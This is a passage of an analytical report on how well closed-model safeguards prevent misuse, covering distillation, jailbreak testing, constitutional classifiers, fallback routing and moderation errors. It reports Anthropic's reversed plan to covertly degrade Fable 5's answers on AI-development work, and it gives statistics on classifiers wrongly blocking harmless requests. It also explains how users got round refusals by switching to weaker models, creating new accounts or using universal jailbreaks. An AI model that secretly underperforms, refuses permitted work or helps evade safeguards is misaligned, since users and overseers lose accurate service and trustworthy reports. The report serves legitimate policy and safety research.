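The September numbers are much larger, but distillation may not have grown as much as they suggest, because Anthropic built new detection tools in the meantime and the counts cover different periods. The numbers do show that distillation continued after Anthropic's response in February.

Anthropic identified the developers partly from internet addresses and information attached to the requests. In February it said that some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen the same groups on their own services. Google has also published on attempts to distil its models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' output.

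Some of the traffic came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic over ten days and showed them Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. Anthropic says that DeepSeek did something similar. The forwarded material included passwords for a Russian government database and footage from surveillance cameras in Chengdu, China. Anthropic could report this because it can read what passes through its closed service, which helps investigators but harms anyone who expected privacy.

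In April 2026 the US government accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns of this kind, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting capabilities from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called this practice, known as distillation, the core of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, and said that Beijing tacitly encourages it but doesn't direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies calling the companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

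Chinese officials had already answered similar accusations in July at talks in Chengdu, where they defended distillation as a standard technique of AI development. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitment, according to a US official quoted in a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce was blunter in public, saying in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations had no evidence behind them and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

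The officials are right that the technique is standard. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says that leading developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to false accounts, stolen keys and breaches of its terms, which the officials' defence of the technique doesn't address. The charge of a double standard has some merit, though. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and news organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally.

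Some evidence comes from Chinese papers and patents rather than from the American companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents, including a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to help train an Alibaba model. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), an earlier Reuters review of over 80 papers and patents, found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These documents confirm that Chinese institutions train models on American output, but not Anthropic's counts or the fraudulent accounts. The Shanghai project also needed so few answers that a provider looking for mass extraction might never have noticed it.

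Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation can't copy all of a leading model's abilities, as AsiaOne notes, and it still requires a lot of computing power. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios.

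Any leak of abilities from a closed model weakens the developer's claim to control them by keeping the weights private. Anthropic says that in its own research, distilling a strong model's reasoning moved another model closer to dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking, even when few of the collected exchanges concerned those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the new one. If the new model's developer then publishes its weights, everyone gains access to some of the abilities the first developer had kept closed.

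### What monitoring and bans achieved

Providers sometimes catch misuse early. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also says that it often finds propaganda operations while they are still writing their material, before there is anything for a social media company to detect.

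Safeguards can limit how much a model helps a user who hasn't been banned, but the user can switch to another model. A researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude used it over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked the riskiest work, so the researcher used older, weaker models, which Anthropic judged had mostly helped with clerical tasks and study design. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

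Bans have been less effective because banned users can return quickly. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer service. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the network that had hidden where the traffic came from, but the operator was back within days. The platform later used more permissive models for questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't say that the scientists meant any harm, and the same research could help with vaccines. Alibaba returned just as quickly, using a second set of accounts after Anthropic banned almost 5,000 in the first.

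Some users got what they needed from Claude before Anthropic banned them. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with a local AI model, so banning the consultant stopped further development but left the system working. In northern Yemen, a group that used Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and by the time it banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that don't depend on Claude.

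Even so, the developer of an open-weight model could have done almost none of this, because it would have had no requests to read and no accounts to ban. A company that hosts an open model can monitor its customers, but they can avoid this by downloading the weights. The cases are therefore good evidence that closed access gives providers a chance to interrupt misuse, but weaker evidence that interrupting it prevents much harm, because several of these groups returned, changed models or kept working without one.

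### The limits of provider-written evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own services. They choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The companies also have commercial and political interests. For example, the Chinese developers Anthropic accused are its competitors, and it used its February findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its claims.

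Outside sources support a few of the published cases. Microsoft's threat researchers published their own account of a method that the Russian espionage group used. All Eyes on Wagner helped confirm the identities of people in the Central African operation. The allegations about Storm-2139 are part of a court case, where defendants can contest them. These checks make it more likely that the published cases happened broadly as described, but they don't cover cases that no company found.

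A provider that stops 100 campaigns in a year has caught 80% of them if there were 125, and 1% if there were 10,000. Its threat reports would look the same in both cases. The reports also leave out people who gave up after a refusal, though those cases would count as successes for closed access. The reports therefore can't show whether safeguards usually fail or usually work.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards and restricted access may explain this. But Fable 5 came out in June, less than three months before the reporting period ended, and the report would also omit any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

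Providers could publish more informative figures, such as the share of realistic mock misuse campaigns that their investigators catch. A company could hire testers to run these campaigns on the live service without warning the investigators, then report how many the investigators found, how long it took and how much the testers had done by then. Laboratory tests of safeguards measure only whether a particular request gets through.

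It would also help to know how common misuse is among all users. The closest evidence in the September report comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic already had reason to watch that group. A random sample of all accounts would avoid this selection bias but would have to be very large. If one account in 100,000 were involved in serious misuse, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Reviewers would also miss misuse by customers whose data the provider doesn't keep.

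Providers could also report how many banned groups return, and how soon. But even complete figures from closed services wouldn't show how much more harm the same people would have done with open weights. Estimating that would require evidence from the victims' side. For example, investigators of cyberattacks could record which AI models the attackers used, where the traces reveal it.

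## How well safeguards hold, and what a refused user can use instead

No safeguard stops everyone, so it is fairer to judge closed access by how much misuse it prevents. That depends on how many would-be misusers get past the safeguards and on what the others can use instead. Tests in which skilled people act as misusers give some idea of how hard the safeguards are to get past. The best evidence about the alternatives is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

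### Tests by outside experts

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for jailbreaks, ways to make a model give answers that its safeguards should block. Universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, are the most worrying kind because someone who wants to build a weapon needs help with many different steps.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests, in which testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried to break. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

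However, some systems had become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to the earlier model, while an expert testing the later one worked for more than seven hours and had to invent a new technique. A novice would probably need far longer. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. The comparison measured only whether the model complied, and a compliant answer can still be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

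Two models are too few to show a trend, and AISI found large differences between systems of the same age. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Testers often found it much easier to get forbidden help with subjects other than biology, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. AISI thinks the effort and money a company puts into its defences matter most.

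Safeguards on poorly defended closed models failed about as quickly as those on open-weight models. Keeping the weights private therefore lets a developer build strong safeguards, but it protects very little if the developer doesn't build them. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. If attackers develop similar tools, the hours of expert labour needed to break a safeguard will become a poorer measure of its strength.

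### Constitutional classifiers

AISI links the progress in biology partly to extra layers of defence such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are safeguard classifiers trained from a written set of rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built the first version:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals.
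2. A language model with no training in refusing requests writes example questions and answers for each category.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and disguising them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request. The other scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

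When a new threat appears, the researchers can rewrite the rules and generate new training examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many requests to be practical as a commercial service.

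Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a more practical version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. This version refused an extra 0.38% of users' requests and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic also reports that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system to make it cheaper to run and harder to fool. The new classifier checks each answer together with the request that prompted it, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in context. To run this classifier less often, the researchers first screen each exchange with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a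 probability of harm. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes its activations anyway. The researchers average the probe's score over recent words so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. When the score is high, which happened in about 5.5% of traffic, the full classifier checks the exchange and the system combines the two scores.

The table shows the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

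| Design | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found / attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer checked together | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| The same, with a cheaper classifier in front | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final design, with the probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model, so expense is no longer much of a reason for a company not to use such a classifier.

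The gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few jailbreaks. At the first generation's rate, they would have expected about four in 198,000 attempts. Even at that rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance, if the attempts were independent. Still, testers found no universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Outside experts had found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, but only with automated tools and a lot of work.

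Anthropic advertises a fall in wrongful refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. Most of that fall doesn't seem to come from the new design, since the first-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% was measured over a month in which the classifier ran on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. It counts every query the system would have refused, harmful or not, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower. The average also hides differences between users, since a biologist may be refused often and someone who asks for recipes may never be. The researchers found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

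Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with a worse model. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on difficult science questions in normal use, but 49% and 32% under two kinds of attack that had worked against the first generation. The large difference between those scores worries Cunningham and colleagues, who think attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

### Requests that could come from either side

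These results are all about weapons, where few honest users need the most dangerous answers. Hacking requests are harder to police because security staff do much of the same work as criminals. A penetration tester, for instance, breaks into a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It aims to block the first, which includes writing ransomware, for everyone. The second is high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as penetration testing. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has a better way to limit access to people it trusts. The third is lower-risk work, such as looking for software flaws that other available models can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but still blocks a large share. The fourth is harmless work such as debugging. Anthropic doesn't intend to block it, but the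 classifiers stop some of it as part of a precautionary "safety margin", which Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the company's tests suggested the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A weaker model answered those questions instead. Anthropic would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut referrals to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

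The classifiers' success is also hard to judge from outside. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch in June, and that Anthropic disputed that it was a real jailbreak. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), a summary of security news, attributes the model's 19-day suspension that summer to a jailbreak. Companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from one that justified suspending a model for everyone.

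Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lacked, works on many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack and is easy to find. If it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it scores 0 regardless of its other features. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, this would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score 0.

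This is the same logic as marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues applied to open models. It implies that a safeguard also stops preventing harm once people can get equivalent help elsewhere. Anthropic's rules for finding software flaws partly reflect this, since the flaws Fable 5 may look for depend on what other models can find.

### Vetting users and pausing releases

A classifier can assess only the text of a conversation, so developers have begun to consider who is sending it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under Project Glasswing. Anthropic now also offers vetted life scientists safeguards that permit more biology requests. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives verified defenders help that other customers rarely get, as the company's tests of GPT-6 Astra on proof-of-concept exploits showed.

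By running these programmes, developers concede one of the critics' points, made by Kapoor and colleagues, that attackers and defenders make similar requests. Anthropic itself says that legitimate and harmful high-risk security work differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Vetting also has weaknesses, since a thief can use a verified customer's key and an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. But a developer can run such a programme only if it controls access to the model, so the programmes also support the argument for keeping weights private.

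In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause had already delayed some launches. It is separate from the six-week training delay that Amodei announced at the same time, and customers can still use Fable 5.2.

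Critics can fairly cite the pause as an admission that a company with some of the best-documented safeguards in the industry doesn't trust them with its next models. But the company also gave up sales because its safeguards fell short, which critics often doubt a developer will do. How much misuse the pause prevents depends on competitors. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a misuser can use that model without waiting for an open-weight one.

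### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. The leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had tested two slightly older open-weight models and found a similar lag.

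Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the choice of tests, so they are less precise than they look. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a much longer lag on private tests than on public ones.

 The table sets the estimates side by side.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
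| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, which may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. AISI suggests this as one reason why estimates of how far they lag differ. Another is that open-weight models may struggle more with long tasks. A serious cyberattack is a long task that nobody publishes as a benchmark, so the estimates of a longer lag may be the better guide to how well open-weight models would perform in one.

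None of these figures measures help with biological weapons. An open-weight developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, which would make its model a poorer substitute in biology than its general ability suggests. AISI tested this approach on open-weight protein models in October 2026. Leaving out the data removed the targeted abilities without much harm to the models' other abilities, but further training might restore what was removed.

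### What a few months are worth

Closed access gives defenders time, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", but the value of that time depends on how fast they can act. Suppose open-weight models will take six months to match a closed model's skill at finding software flaws. A company that can find and fix its flaws in three months will finish in time, but a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment won't. The hospital may even be worse off in the meantime, because attackers can study a published fix to learn how to attack systems that haven't installed it. Six months might be enough to improve screening of DNA orders, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new virus.

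The buffer also shrinks if defenders can't use the model. Programmes such as Glasswing give some defenders early access, but small organisations outside them have to wait for general release or for fixes from their suppliers. Distillation may shorten the buffer further.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people want to misuse a new closed model and 20 of them defeat its safeguards. Of the 80 who fail, 60 switch to an open-weight model that is good enough for their purpose. The other 20 need something only the closed model can do, so closed access stops them until open models catch up.

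The number stopped is 100 × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *s*), where *b* is the share who break the safeguards and *s* is the share of the rest who have a good enough substitute. In the example, *b* is 20% and *s* is 75%.

| Break the safeguards (*b*) | Have a substitute (*s*) | Stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 20 |
| 0% | 75% | 25 |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 |
| 20% | 95% | 4 |
| 20% | 0% | 80 |

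With these numbers, even perfect safeguards would stop only five more people, because most of those refused have a substitute. Reducing the share with a substitute from 75% to 50% would stop 20 more. The lag affects how long closed access stops people, not how many it stops at first. If the 20 people stopped under the original numbers all try on the day the closed model comes out, a four-month lag delays them by a total of 80 person-months and a ten-month lag by 200.

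Counting misusers doesn't account for how dangerous each one is. If the 20 who break the safeguards are skilled criminals, each likely to do ten times as much harm as anyone else, closed access prevents only about 7% of the potential harm. If the 20 it stops are the more dangerous ones instead, it prevents about 71%. The example also leaves out any harm prevented because 60 misusers end up with a weaker model, or because the provider catches and bans some after they get in.

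Researchers know the lag best of these numbers, though it varies with the test. Nobody knows *b* for real misusers. AISI and Anthropic measured how long paid experts took, which can't be converted into a share of criminals without knowing how skilled and patient the criminals are. The share with a substitute is just as uncertain, because threat reports describe people who moved to other models but can't show how many gave up. *s* should also include people who switch to a competitor's closed model, which may be easier to jailbreak.

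The share of people with a substitute is probably lowest just after a closed model gains a new ability, so better safeguards matter most then. If nobody had a substitute, cutting *b* from 20% to zero would stop 20 more people instead of five. The detailed figures Cunningham and colleagues published come from tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and older models, which are all much less capable than the strongest models Anthropic now sells.

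## What users and researchers can see of moderation decisions

Safeguards also block people who mean no harm, and those people often can't tell what happened to their request. The company may not say which rule it applied, whether a classifier or the model itself refused, or whether a different model wrote the answer. It may also close an account without saying why. If it keeps its error rate private, outsiders can't tell whether a complaint reflects a rare mistake or a common one.

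A company can disclose some details of its moderation decisions and withhold others. Anthropic's API marks refusals by a classifier and usually names a category, but customers don't know how many similar refusals are mistakes. When OpenAI pauses an answer for a safety check, the user may see a notice. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, this notice doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. A user who disagrees can try a narrower request or give the answer a thumbs-down. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks harmless work, the user can send its support staff the exact safety message, the time and the request's ID. The user learns that the subject was sensitive, but may have to guess which part of the request caused the block.

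### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

Fallback routing has caused some of the loudest complaints, beginning with ChatGPT in September 2025. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow its safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

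OpenAI had reason to be careful, because that spring it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, flatter users and even affirm suicidal feelings, as The Decoder recounts. But many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and disliked its successor's colder tone. ChatGPT began moving them to other models partway through a conversation without notifying them. One user's technical review found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model, as did questions about the model's own persona. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying subscribers were angry because they had chosen one model and were getting another.

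Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded late that month in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Turley said that OpenAI was testing the system, that it switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. He also said the system applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", a far broader category than acute distress.

OpenAI had announced the policy in general terms, but users couldn't see when it applied to them. They would only think to ask if they already suspected that they had been switched to another model. Even then the answer might not help, because the model that receives the question may not be the one that wrote the previous reply. Telling a distressed person that software has judged them distressed might do some harm, but OpenAI could have avoided that by showing the model's name beside every answer.

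### Suspected hacking requests in Codex

OpenAI used rerouting again in early 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company used classifiers to detect signs of suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but acknowledged that legitimate security work and work unrelated to security might also be rerouted.

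At first, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice of rerouting. OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days, and in the meantime users could find the name of the responding model in their request logs. One subscriber did so on February 12, according to *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News. The subscriber had used Codex since the morning, noticed in the afternoon that it had become slower and felt different, turned on logging, and found GPT-5.2 listed in the log. The subscriber later wrote that the rerouting returned even after they verified their identity with OpenAI. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's description of the system.

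Some of OpenAI's checks applied to whole accounts, so a flagged programmer could lose the stronger model for ordinary work too. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Until then, people could regain access by proving their identity to join its Trusted Access programme, though OpenAI accepted that this wouldn't suit everyone. Users could also report a mistaken flag with a feedback command.

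API customers were due to get a clearer signal. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI's plan to temporarily suspend a customer's access to the model if suspicious traffic exceeded "defined thresholds", and to return an error with the code "cyber_policy". Losing access is more disruptive than getting a weaker model, but the customer knows it has happened. A programmer who doesn't know that the model has changed may spend hours looking for the fault in their own instructions.

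### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limits

Anthropic was more open about most of its fallback routing when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It said that requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation would go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and that users would be told each time. It reported fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that API customers who hadn't turned on fallback got a marked refusal instead.

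The biology classifier was broad enough to affect some people who had nothing to do with laboratories. When Anthropic narrowed it in August, the company said users should see far fewer switches on everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results or understand symptoms.

Anthropic handled a fourth subject in secret. The original system card, in a passage preserved by Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, said Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests to help develop leading AI models. Examples included building systems to train models across many computers and designing AI chips. The limits would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 itself would go on answering. Anthropic listed three ways to make the answers worse:

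- It could alter the prompt, the text the model receives.
- It could use steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- It could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of weights to change how the model behaves.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Out of a billion requests, 0.03% would be 300,000.

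This hid more from users than unannounced rerouting, because someone who asked which model had answered could have received a truthful reply and still not known that Anthropic had weakened the answer. A researcher who tried an idea with Fable 5's help and got a poor result might have dropped the idea, even though the weakened help had caused the result. Outside testers evaluating the model on AI development tasks would also have measured the restricted version without knowing it.

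Researchers and developers objected to the policy within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the effect on scientists who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease, although Anthropic said the limits were narrow and wouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research.

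Some of these critics opposed the restriction itself, while others objected only to its secrecy. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for not wanting others to build leading models with Fable, but calls hiding the limits a serious mistake.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within about two days. Flagged requests now go visibly to an Opus model, as they do for the other subjects. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust. Anthropic said it had been able to aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms.

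Hiding the safeguard can make it harder to evade, because someone who sees a notice after each blocked request can keep changing the wording until the notice stops appearing. An Anthropic spokesperson also warned that users might get more false alarms after the change. But the people Anthropic most wanted to stop were skilled AI developers, who could compare Fable 5's answers with another model's or test whether its code worked. They would have been harder to fool than a student with no other source to check.

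Anthropic has since been more explicit about how its safeguards inconvenience ordinary users. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it announced a new classifier that blocked a reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. It warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. Newer models use similar safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a narrow set of higher-risk requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are either sent to a less capable model or blocked.

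### Testing moderation from outside

Users can notice when a service treats them badly, but they can't tell from their own experience whether it treats some groups worse than others. Researchers can find this out by sending many carefully chosen texts and comparing the results.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation APIs, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. Companies use these services to screen posts on their own platforms, so they differ from the classifiers that guard a chatbot, but their rules are also hidden. The paper analysed five million queries based on four datasets, looking for legitimate speech that was flagged (over-moderation) and hate speech that was let through (under-moderation).

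Hartmann and colleagues found that all five moderation services missed too much coded hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. The services also wrongly flagged replies that challenged hatred, slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed, and texts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. These errors arise because the services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict whether a text was hateful, but a text can name a group in order to defend it or attack a group in code without naming it. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. The researchers want providers to give customers more guidance on choosing a threshold and to be more open about the services' limits.

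The study shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about a classifier without seeing inside it. This was easier because a moderation API is designed to judge texts. A chatbot's safeguards are harder to test this way because they refuse few ordinary requests. Suppose a service wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless questions from one group and 0.1% from another. A researcher would need about 47,000 questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The questions would also have to resemble what people really ask, and only the company has a full record of that.

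The researcher would then have to work out what each response meant. Refusals by the model itself look like ordinary answers. If a service reroutes requests without saying so, the researcher might record a weaker model's answer as the stronger model's. Differences in how a service treats accounts also make responses harder to interpret. A test with many suspicious questions may get the researcher banned.

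### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags when malicious requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a billion requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. If the classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, it correctly flags 950 requests and raises about 500,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 530 is real.

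These numbers are invented, though 0.05% matches the share of live queries that Cunningham and colleagues' final classifier would have refused. The result depends heavily on how common misuse is, as the table shows. Each row assumes a billion requests and a classifier that catches 95% of malicious ones.

| Malicious requests | Harmless requests flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
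|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 950 | about 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 950 | about 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 9,500 | about 500,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 95,000 | about 500,000 | 16% |

Catching every malicious request in the first row would add only 50 true alarms and leave the 500,000 false ones. A second check would help much more. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 900 true and 5,000 false alarms would remain, so roughly 15% would be real. This estimate is optimistic because two classifiers are likely to make some of the same mistakes, but it shows why OpenAI sends messages flagged by its fast classifier to a slower, more careful model.

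Whether half a million false alarms is too many depends on the consequences of each one. If the user gets a short delay or an answer from a slightly weaker model, a company could reasonably accept that many to stop 950 attempts at something terrible. Closing half a million accounts would be much harder to defend. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false alarms by using a safety margin.

A company can reduce wrongful bans by waiting for several flags before it bans someone. If each harmless request had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one flag but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. In practice the flags aren't independent, because a virologist or penetration tester may send the same kind of borderline request every day and collect flags much faster than a novelist who sends as many requests. A rule based on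 repeated flags would therefore protect most people but concentrate wrongful bans on honest experts in sensitive fields.

Appeals matter because they let users add information that the company lacked, such as an employer's authorisation to test a network, whereas running the same classifier on the same text again achieves little. But users will find it hard to add this information without knowing what the problem was.

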